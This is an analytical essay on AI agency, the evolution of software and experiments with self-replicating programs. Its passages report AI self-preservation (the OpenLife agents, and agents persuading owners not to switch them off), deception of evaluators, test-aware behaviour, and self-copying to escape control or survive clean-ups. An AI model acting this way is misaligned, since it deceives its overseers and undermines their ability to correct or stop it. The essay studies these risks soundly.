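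Kiefer thinks the formula is only part of the explanation. In a living thing, physical fluctuations themselves produce the variety, so the creature doesn't need to calculate it. Kiefer compares life to a fire, which grows by itself once somebody has arranged the wood, and a digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on where somebody put the flames and could be spelled out just as well in light bulbs. In Kiefer's view, genuine desire therefore needs a strong form of what Hinton calls mortal computation, in which a system's thinking and its physics are inseparable. If so, developers can't build a machine that has both genuine motivation and the easy copying Hinton describes.

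Kiefer uses this to explain why AI systems cheat on their objectives. A robot whose score depends on seeing no mess may switch off its camera. People do similar things when they take drugs. But people can also come to want something else, and experiments have shown that they can lastingly weaken even innate fears. A program might alter its sensors or its score, but Kiefer argues that it would have no motive to change the basic rules that make the score matter to it, because any such motive would have to come from those rules.

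This is also why Kiefer thinks hardware matters for moral agency. Kant and Aristotle both held, in different ways, that a moral person isn't controlled by any single inclination. Kiefer traces that freedom to uncertainty at the highest level of a person's goals, which leaves every goal open to revision.

Engineers could respond by giving the computer a source of physical randomness, such as a chip that measures electrical noise. In a footnote, Kiefer calls this a first step and adds that in living things the variability pervades the whole system. But Kiefer's argument doesn't make clear why more randomness would give a computer desires. If engineers added true randomness to every synapse of emulated Ana, her decisions would become a little less predictable, and it is hard to see why she would begin to care about them. Living things also meet Kiefer's criterion very easily. Kiefer accepts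 that it makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings, and that useful agreement needs much more.

Kiefer doubts that simulated agents would develop into successful schemers, because they lack the motives. Yet Kiefer also describes a text-predicting system that could learn to take over resources so that it received only easily predicted inputs. It would do this without wanting anything in Kiefer's sense. Kiefer expects the most serious immediate danger to come from trusting systems that only appear to be coherent agents.

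### Dust and silicon

Jaeger holds that living and non-living matter differ in how they are organised, not in what they are made of. Two papers from 2026 try to specify what kind of organisation is necessary.

*Life as Plasmas*, by Nicolás Hinrichs and colleagues, is about specks of dust in an electrically charged gas. The specks repel one another, but a continuous flow of charged particles can create attractions that hold them together in spiral strings, which in turn channel the flow. If the power goes off, the strings fall apart at once, and nobody can pause and restart them. Hinrichs and colleagues think this gives the dust something at stake that a simulation of it would lack.

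They propose that a candidate for life must have a steady supply of usable energy and release entropy into its surroundings. Its past must predict its future much better than its surroundings do. It must use energy to preserve information, which rules out crystals and hard drives, and respond to noise without being destroyed by it. They argue that the dust meets these conditions, though they don't consider it alive. In the laboratory it depends on a voltage that the experimenters supply, and it can't pass on information as genes do. Biologists who define life by Darwinian evolution would therefore not count the dust as alive, and might be more willing to count some software.

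Hinrichs and colleagues tested three of their measures by comparing a model of convection, in which outside heat drives the pattern, with a model of a chemical pattern that maintains itself and divides. Two measures differed in the opposite direction to their prediction. The measure of self-prediction was 0.948 for convection and 0.988 for the self-maintaining pattern, a difference too small and too confounded to support the theory. They attribute the results to their choice of what to observe, and they claim no measured difference in closure, the property of maintaining the conditions for one's own existence. They also say the theory would be undermined by one result, a digital system reaching human-level cognition without using a prohibitive amount of energy. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came two months later, goes some way towards that result, at least in mathematics.

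The inability to pause also looks less important because some living things can pause. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then implant them, and tiny animals called tardigrades can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive in water. A frozen embryo has no process to maintain and no flow of energy, but thawing it doesn't create a new kind of thing. If an organism can stop and restart and still count as having aims of its own, a program's ability to do the same doesn't by itself show that it lacks them.

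*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, by Erik Bekkers and Anna Ciaunica, emphasizes the boundary that a system makes for itself. They hold that consciousness is fundamental and that a self-producing organism is what an individual conscious subject looks like from outside. Readers can assess the point about boundaries without accepting this metaphysics. A person ends at the skin, which the body builds and repairs. It is much less clear where an AI system ends, since it might be one chip, a whole data centre, or several data centres and the power station.

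Bekkers and Ciaunica reply to two arguments for counting existing machines as alive. Training an AI system, which developers sometimes call "growing" it, only changes numbers stored on existing hardware, whereas an embryo builds its body. A data centre consumes energy, as a metabolism does, but its hardware doesn't depend on the program continuing. If the power fails, the chips just stop, while an animal that can't metabolise starts to decay. If silicon ever did produce itself, they would call it a new form of life.

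### Six agents on a budget

Nobody has built such a thing, but in *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give software something to lose. They set up six agents, each a language model with a lasting memory, internet access and a monthly budget. Every use of the model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. They gave the agents no task and ran them for about twelve weeks.

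At first, the first agent woke every five minutes, even at night. At three cents each, the 96 wake-ups in an eight-hour night would cost nearly $3. The agent was spending most of its daily budget on waking up only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agent then chose the name sami and rewrote the file that described who it was, addressing it to "the next self who wakes up". Later, when mass posting online got little response and one reader dismissed it as slop, the agents turned to more distinctive writing and to building relationships. One of them eventually earned some money from outside the project.

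Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life, and they describe the project as a proof of concept without controls. People opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, and the agents could find out about the experiment. The behaviour therefore shows that a language model can play the part of a self-preserving agent when its circumstances encourage it, but it is weak evidence of a drive.

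The budget shows how far the agents are from the biological standard. An agent dies when its money runs out because the researchers made that rule, and they could prevent the death with one payment, whereas nobody decided that a starving wolf should die. The agents also didn't make the computers they ran on.

OpenLife's agents come closer to the standard in *Against Coercion* (2026), which holds that a digital system with the right functions could be a genuine agent. It would have to protect its own continued operation, start actions by itself, keep its beliefs and intentions over time, respond to reasons and have a stable personality. OpenLife's agents do some of this, though how well is debatable. Like the biological criteria, these require an agent to look after itself, but they apply regardless of what the system is made of or who built it.

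The dispute between the two standards is partly about what people want to use the word "agent" for. If the question is whether something can have interests, so that we could wrong it by switching it off, it seems reasonable to ask whether anything is at stake for it. Its functions are a better guide to what it will do. A program that reliably moves its files to another computer whenever someone tries to delete them is hard to delete, whether or not anything is at stake for it.

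### From having no aims to having no power

Jaeger infers that an AI system "running free" is extremely unlikely, and that people would do better to worry about the harm that narrow AI does to human behaviour. The inference depends on two claims. One is that algorithms can't have the capabilities they would need to run free, which the evidence since 2023 has made much harder to believe. The other is that algorithms depend on people for their goals, their hardware and their effects on the world.

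Suppose a landlord sets up a program to let flats and buy more with the rent. The program has a bank account, runs a company and files the company's paperwork. The landlord then dies, and nobody else knows about the arrangement. If the company starts with ten flats and earns 5% a year after costs, and flat prices don't change, it will have about 115 flats after fifty years. Although the program never chose its goal and somebody else supplied everything it acts through, it can still evict people, and it no longer does so on anyone's behalf.

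The example is artificial, because a tax office or a bank would probably ask questions soon. But those questions would stop the program because institutions check who controls money, not because the program wasn't alive. A program could also depart from its assigned goal, as OpenAI's 2026 reports of agents exceeding their instructions show. If an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, it is odd to say it was acting for either of them.

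Lawyers have reason to care about such effects whatever philosophers decide about aims. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, uses words like "want" to mean only that an agent acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results. This is roughly the minimal sense of agency, and Omohundro's chess robot needs no more than that to have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though somebody else gave it the goal of winning.

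Lacking aims of its own might still make a system less powerful. When its surroundings change, an animal has to find some way to live, while a program whose instructions no longer fit may carry on uselessly or stop. The landlord's program might go on buying flats in a city that everybody is leaving. But its designer could avoid this by giving it a broader goal, such as making money in whatever way works best, and companies have good commercial reasons to prefer programs that adapt.

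Other writers who deny that today's systems are true agents are less reassured by this than Jaeger is. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as "a library-that-talks" that isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own norms, and mostly doesn't begin or sustain its interactions with the world. But they warn that people who dismiss the models as mere statistics overlook what the models can do, and so overlook the risks. Bekkers and Ciaunica expect that a superintelligence without a living body would be "a powerful agent" without the restraint that comes from shared vulnerability.

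People can also give influence to a system that has no aims. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees that language models lack autonomy, but notes that millions of people use them every day as conversation partners or coworkers. A manager who follows a program's advice on whom to dismiss gives the program influence over other people's lives.

The stronger part of Jaeger's argument is that machines depend on people. But this dependence limits their power only while people are willing and able to withdraw their help, as with a king who depends on cooks and farmers. To meet most of the biological test for agency, machines would have to make their own parts from raw materials and keep themselves supplied with energy. They would need the same abilities to manage without people, but they could become very powerful long before they had them. If people waited for machines to pass the test before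 worrying about control, by then they would have lost the ability to stop the machines by refusing to work.

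## Does natural selection act on software as it acts on organisms?

Natural selection involves no planning, yet it made wolves intent on staying alive, and it doesn't require cells or a metabolism. If it also worked on software, programs could come to act as though they wanted to survive and spread, even if they failed every biological test for having aims of their own.

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Darwin already applied natural selection to languages.

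Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development is likely to meet all the conditions for natural selection. Many companies build models and many customers adapt them, so models vary. Developers usually start from an earlier model or reuse its design and training data, so new models resemble old ones. Popular models get more copies and more imitators. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Google's rival browser, Chrome.

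The weak point in the case that natural selection acts on software seems to be reproduction, because people do nearly all the copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human help. But Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the copying or the choosing. A bull whose breeder mails its frozen semen to farms still has offspring, though it never meets their mothers.

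The Price equation, named after George Price, shows how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z) over the offspring

Here z is the trait, f is an individual's fitness (how many offspring it leaves), f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average trait among an individual's offspring. The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more offspring. The other term measures how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait.

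Suppose three equally common customer-service models flatter the customer in 10%, 20% and 30% of their replies. For each copy running this year, firms run one copy of the first model next year, two of the second and three of the third. If the copies are exact, average flattery rises from 20% to 23.3%, even if no firm wanted flattery. If developers also retrain every model to flatter five percentage points less, the average falls to 18.3%. In wild animals, changes to what is inherited come mostly from random mutation, which people don't control, whereas in software people can make such changes large and choose their direction.

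### Copies that are too good

| | Mammals | Bacteria | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying mistakes | Rare and random | Rare and random | Practically none |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and sex | Mutation and borrowed genes | Training, editing and merging |
| Offspring inherit what parents learned | Only through teaching | Rarely | Yes, in the weights |
| Exchange between separate lineages | Rare | Common | Common |
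| Time per generation | Months to decades | Under an hour at best | Months for a large new model, hours for an adapted one |

Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for DNA copying, after repair, of at most about one in ten billion base pairs. At that rate, a human cell copying its six billion base pairs would make less than one mistake on average. Software can be copied even more accurately, because a computer can check a copied file and copy it again if a single bit is wrong. This accuracy hinders natural selection, which stops when there is no variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because the viruses multiply without varying. Someone or something has to change an AI model to produce a new variant.

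Exact copying also lets delicate designs survive. Harris explains this with a result from biology called survival of the flattest. Imagine that designs vary in two respects, and that fitness falls off in a bell shape around the best design. With random mutation, the long-run growth rate of a population is

λ = f_max × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where f_max is the fitness of the best design and ν measures how widely offspring scatter compared with the width of the peak. A design with a fitness of 10 on a narrow peak (ν = 1) grows at only 3.8, because most of its offspring fall off the peak. A design with a fitness of 6 on a broad peak (ν = 0.01) grows at 5.4 and wins. If copies were exact, the first design would win easily. Software can therefore keep a finely tuned design that random mutation would ruin in an organism.

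Models inherit what their parent models learned. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and it mostly does not occur in animals. Developers can also merge the weights of related models.

Writers draw opposite conclusions from such borrowing. Boudry and Friederich think that sharing improvements between lineages tangles the family tree so much that natural selection "loses traction". The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports a comparison with bacteria, which evolve faster because one strain can take resistance genes from another. The comparison with bacteria is the better guide, because borrowing makes their ancestry harder to trace but doesn't prevent them from evolving drug resistance in hospitals.

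Hendrycks emphasizes generation time and expects that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. A billion generations in eighty years would mean one every two and a half seconds, which is plausible for short programs or written instructions but not for large models that take months to train. Bacteria reproduce faster than those models, so speed alone can't explain why evolving software would be more dangerous than evolving bacteria.

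### Agents that mustn't get caught

Hendrycks's argument rests on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls a thing selfish if it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. For example, the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner.

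In Hendrycks's story, competition between companies selects which AI agents spread. Most firms tell their agents never to break the law, but a few tell them only to avoid getting caught. The agents with looser instructions can do everything the others can, and occasionally something else profitable, so other firms copy them. Firms that still check every decision fall behind and start checking less. Agents that persuade their owners not to switch them off last longer. Eventually agents design other agents, so the original developers' intentions matter less and less.

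A small reproductive advantage would be enough for unscrupulous agents to become common. If they start as 1% of the population and leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest, they reach half the population after about 94 generations. That would take under two years with a new generation every week, but more than two thousand years with human generations of 25 years. If fines and lawsuits turned the 5% advantage into a 5% disadvantage, the unscrupulous agents would die out instead.

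Animals evolve to help others mainly when those others are relatives or are likely to return the help. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, because we are not the machines' relatives, and machines that surpassed us at everything would eventually gain little from trading with us. He argues that even if some developers built kind agents, other developers' less kind agents would outcompete them.

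This definition of selfishness is very broad, however. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also calls an AI selfish if it helps people build AI that is cleverer but harder to understand. By this standard, spreadsheets that put bookkeepers out of work were selfish. Evolution may well favour AI that is selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the AI will lie to its owners or resist being switched off.

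### Cocker spaniels and fighting dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them predicts very little about what will evolve. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations lie closer to or further from the clearest cases of natural selection. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but imperfect, change is gradual, and individuals succeed because of their own traits. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink but have no clearly defined offspring.

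Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference for AI is how much intelligent agents direct selection. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but for many generations people killed or refused to breed dogs that bit them, so most dogs are friendly. Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates.

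On this view, Hendrycks's argument uses two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, which includes breeding, is enough to show that AI evolves, but the conclusion that AI will become selfish requires the narrow meaning, in which nobody does the choosing. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. That is correct for Lewontin's conditions, but the distinction matters a great deal to whether an animal is safe to live with, as the difference between dogs and wolves shows.

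Organisms can also reproduce very successfully by serving people. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammals by weight, so cows have done far better than wolves. Breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them, and saying that the spaniels' genes use the ears to manipulate people adds nothing to that explanation.

They acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They claim only that the breeder's wishes decide the outcome. They add that competition between sellers needn't make products worse, since airlines compete and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

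The airline example fits harms that fall on the customer. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, but a firm whose AI agent secretly cheats a competitor may be happy with the agent. Pressure against that agent would have to come from courts, regulators or the cheated competitor. Boudry and Friederich include liability law and regulation among the pressures on AI, but whether those pressures are strong enough depends on governments, so a general argument about breeding can't establish that they are.

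Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that knows how its breeders select AIs and hides its selfishness from them. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. This reply works against Hendrycks's argument, but the selfishness could come from something other than evolution. Omohundro's chess robot never evolved, and it has reasons to deceive anyone who might unplug it. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as a separate argument.

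### Breeding for brains

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and their control erodes.

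The breeder scenario is already common. Researchers use evolutionary methods to improve the instructions they give to language models, and a system called AutoML-Zero rediscovered basic machine learning ideas by evolving short programs from simple arithmetic. The ecosystem scenario exists mainly in sealed digital worlds such as Tierra, where parasites evolved among self-copying programs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that even the breeder scenario may not stay safe. Breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to fence in. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts this with AI, which developers breed for cognitive ability. People control animals largely by being smarter than they are, so each success would reduce the advantage that lets breeders keep control.

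Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become no harder to control, even though developers have for decades selected them for greater ability. In Boudry's view, a desire to dominate would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because developers now want AI to find security flaws, make long plans and persuade people, all of which would help a program to escape, whereas playing better chess would not. Boudry is right that ability is not a motive, but in Carlsmith's terms it raises the chance that an attempt to gain power would succeed, so a weaker motive is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Breeding for intelligence therefore weakens one of the breeder's two protections and leaves people relying on the other, the AI's character.

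The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Once a company releases a model's weights, hobbyists, firms and criminals can all copy and change them, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this is more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan. Many breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, as they have produced many kinds of dog. But this variety is not very reassuring if a single kind can do serious damage. Although people choose to make each copy, nobody can stop everyone else from making more.

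Boudry's letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argues that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. They present the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The longer essay replies that the program reproduces mainly by doing well on coding tests that people chose. When language models deceive, Boudry thinks they are mostly continuing the kind of story they have been given, and developers retrain them afterwards.

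If AI did go feral, attempts to destroy it would favour the variants that were hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies, including 100 of an evasive variant, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. After three clean-ups, about one ordinary copy and 12 evasive ones remain. If these multiply back to a million, more than 90% will be evasive, and the next clean-up will work much less well. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that researchers therefore want control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

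Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or malice. But Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, which gives this view some support. The support is limited because a parasite that kills every host dies too, while a feral program would face that risk only as long as it needed people to keep its computers running.

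Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so will miss rare failures. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a developer who ran 100,000 tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Over a billion tasks, the model would fail about a thousand times. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers without permission.

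Their appeal to caution is less persuasive. They say that when society could collapse, the only acceptable policy is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This would justify almost any restriction, since some expert can usually imagine a disaster. And although they call the threat too grave to leave to intuition in their title, they rest part of their case on their own intuition, which agrees with Hendrycks's. The two sides disagree less about policy than the argument suggests, because Boudry also thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents.

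A ban would need a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking whether a system can become a lineage. Inspectors would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its memories or tools persist in those copies, whether it can change itself, whether something rewards some variants over others, and whether it can reach outside resources such as rented computers. Developers would keep records of which models and agents descend from which, and no agent could deploy itself without supervision.

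This is probably the most useful proposal in the exchange, because an inspector can check most of these properties without settling what the system wants. Agents like those in OpenLife, which have a lasting memory, a file they can rewrite, a budget that can run out and internet access, have every property except the ability to start copies. An owner could add that by giving an agent permission to rent a server. Rana and Singh call for thresholds but give no numbers. They don't say how much inheritance is too much, or whether a system with four of the properties should face the same rules as one with all five.

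### A breeder who can't choose the litter

AI now does part of the work of developing AI, as METR found at Anthropic. Harris's theory covers the case where AI systems design their own successors and people decide which ones get computers to run on. People would then be like dog breeders who can choose among the puppies but have no say in which are born.

In the model, each program proposes new programs with certain probabilities, which people can't control. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that people give its descendants. The amounts of every program in one generation, y(t), determine the next:

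y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

F multiplies each program's amount by its fitness, and Q divides the result among the designs that the program proposes. The possible designs form a tree that branches forever, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that shares almost nothing with it.

Fitness needn't rise under these rules. If each program proposes only one successor and each successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose. But suppose the fitness of programs in the tree has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which will only ever produce more copies like itself. Harris shows that average fitness then converges to that limit.

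Suppose the first program has a fitness of 1, the next design has 2, and every later design has 0.5. The table compares what happens if no program is ever locked with what happens if a tenth of each program's descendants are locked copies.

| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Locked copies of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0% |
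| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.42 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Nearly 100% |

The locked copies preserve the best design while later designs get worse, and the locked copies take over because people give them four times as much computing. Animals can't preserve a design this way. A champion racehorse's foals may be slow, and even a clone would pass on its genes with some mutations. Locking software is easy because it takes little more than keeping a file.

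Fitness here is whatever people reward, which may not be what they want. Harris also considers a case in which an AI's fitness is its real usefulness plus its skill at deceiving the people who judge it, and the two evolve independently. Under the same conditions, evolution drives both to their maximum. Suppose usefulness can add at most 6 to fitness and deception at most 3. A lineage with both at their maximum has a fitness of 9, and an equally useful honest lineage has 6. If the two lineages start at the same size, the deceptive one is about 58 times as large after ten generations.

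This is a problem for the reassuring version of the domestication argument. People in the model have complete control over which programs reproduce, yet they still end up with deceptive ones, because they can select only for what they can see. This result requires that deception increase fitness. If developers usually catch deception and retrain or drop the AI model, as Boudry says they do, deception reduces fitness and the same mathematics implies that it will disappear. Harris's theorem can't show whether deception raises or lowers fitness in practice.

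Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. But Vaid's agents learned to cheat on that kind of automatic check, and Harris accepts that AI could still exploit flaws in the tests. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, merging of programs, and AIs that change their designs in response to what people do, which might include proposing different successors after detecting how people were choosing.

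### Losing a bull and losing a file

Boudry and Friederich's central claim still holds. A program that people select for test scores will evolve different traits from one that competes for memory in Tierra, even on the same chip, just as dogs evolved different traits from wolves. When people choose whatever charms them, they will get both charming dogs and charming chatbots, although dogs are flesh and chatbots are software. Control over copying therefore predicts which traits will spread much better than substrate does.

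But the substrate affects how easily people can keep that control and how serious the consequences are if they lose it. An escaped bull needs grass, cows and several years to produce a feral herd. Domestication also leaves many animals poorly suited to the wild, though *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, points out that some thrive there anyway. By contrast, when a model leaks, its developer loses control of every copy that anyone makes from it, and the first thousand could be running the same day.

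Digital storage also helps careful developers, who can restore an earlier version of a model or delete every copy on their own computers. If a copy of one of the largest models gets out, some control over it remains for now, because each running copy needs equipment that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the owners of that equipment can refuse to run it. This doesn't limit the spread of models small enough to run on a home computer.

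## What have experiments with self-copying programs shown?

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself, and put it in a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The copies competed for space and processor time, and occasional errors made them differ. As Ray reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), some descendants became parasites, which used a neighbour's copying code instead of carrying their own. Others became immune to them, and some exploited the parasites.

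Ray ran this world, called Tierra, on a simulated computer with its own machine language. Programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might escape, and would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Ray also doubted that they would evolve much, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions and let a program locate code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address, so more programs still worked after a random change.

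Avida, a similar world from 1993, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. The hardest one, EQU, takes nearly 20 instructions that must fit together precisely. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study in which 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when simpler operations also earned rewards, which rose with difficulty. Zaman and colleagues removed the graded rewards, and no population evolved EQU. When they added parasites, 17 of 50 did. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same operations. It took 80% of the host's processor time, so hosts did better if they switched to operations the parasites lacked.

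### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both started with a replicator that a person had written, but the experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. Its "soup" held 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again, without rewarding any particular behaviour. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program could overwrite its partner or itself.

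Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The proportion was about the same when the researchers turned off random mutation. It was only 3 in 1,000 when they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, so the random starting programs rarely included a replicator that could take over. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

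Knierim, Versari and colleagues, again including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, have since revised this conclusion in *BFF* (2026). The earlier method detected replicators only once they dominated the soup. The new test recognises a single replicator, so the team could count how many programs they had to examine before finding the first.

| Where the programs came from | Programs examined before the first replicator, on average |
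|---|---|
| The soup, with programs rewriting one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Random draws from a suitable mixture of programs therefore produced replicators more than ten times as fast as the soup did. The programs needed to interact only once a replicator existed, because it spreads by overwriting others.

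How readily replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has just one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version, and none arose in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string of that length would be a replicator about once in 10^60 tries. The researchers call such languages "computational substrates", but all the languages can run on the same chip, so the physical substrate doesn't explain the difference.

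### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

Replicators in the 2024 soup only copied themselves. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also gave programs problems to solve. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, an old processor, divided them into 32 groups, and gave each group a formula to calculate. A program that passed a test on three inputs interacted with a partner up to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for one that failed. The system didn't copy programs for them, so a program that calculated well but couldn't copy itself eventually disappeared.

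The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Programs that copied a whole block with a single instruction then displaced them. This method took only a few bytes, which left room for calculation. It also survived mutations better, so it took over even when there were no problems to solve, though considerably sooner when there were.

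Cicala and colleagues also penalized long calculations during the test, but not during copying. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to distinguish the two phases. One of the processor's storage slots always held zero during copying, but during a test it held the test input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. These programs stopped early if the slot held a nonzero number and otherwise kept running.

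Boudry and Friederich argued that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. These programs had no motives to hide, yet selection alone made them behave differently when tested. The difference was harmless because they still gave the right answers and only did less work. But breeders who rely on tests could also end up selecting programs that behave differently in harmful ways.

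Giving the whole population one formula at a time solved at most 15 of the simplest formulas, even with 32 times as many programs per formula. The linked groups did much better because 5% of pairings could cross from one group to another, so a program that had solved an easy formula could end up working on a hard one. When the system copied programs exactly, the population solved more of the hard formulas than when programs had to evolve their own copying. A company that wants capable models therefore has little reason to let them copy themselves.

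### Why theft stayed limited

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, tested a simple kind of selfishness by giving programs the ability to steal. They started with 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes and gave each 24 units of energy per round. Each instruction used one unit. When two programs met, both ran at once, and a program with three times its partner's energy was three times as likely to execute the next instruction. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but lost a fifth of it.

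Suppose a theft takes 10 units and a program needs 11 instructions to copy itself, which is enough for an efficient hand-written replicator. The table shows a program's energy gain from one meeting.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

A program ends up with 8 more units if it steals than if it doesn't, whatever its partner does, but two programs that both steal end up with less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and usually expect stealing to win if the players meet at random and can't remember one another.

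Theft stayed limited even under those conditions. Across the six sizes of theft that Jha and colleagues compared, thieves made up between 8% and 31% of the population on average. That proportion hardly changed when they varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%, so the energy wasted in theft doesn't fully explain the limit. Their explanation is that programs that don't steal build up energy reserves over many rounds, and that programs with more energy run faster, so they can overwrite a thief before it has finished.

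A simplified model supports the explanation. Programs that stole energy took over when energy stolen during a meeting counted in deciding which program would copy itself, but died out when only the energy from before the meeting counted. Where the energy supply varied from place to place, populations that mixed at random ended up with simpler and poorer programs than populations in which programs met only their neighbours.

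Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal, even though it still reproduces by overwriting its partner's code. Their result counts against the idea that competition always rewards theft. But it gives people little reassurance, because the programs only avoided wasting energy that they might later use themselves.

### Language models as replicators

Programs of 32 bytes are far simpler than chatbots. Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested whether a language model could reproduce and evolve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes five ways it might do so.

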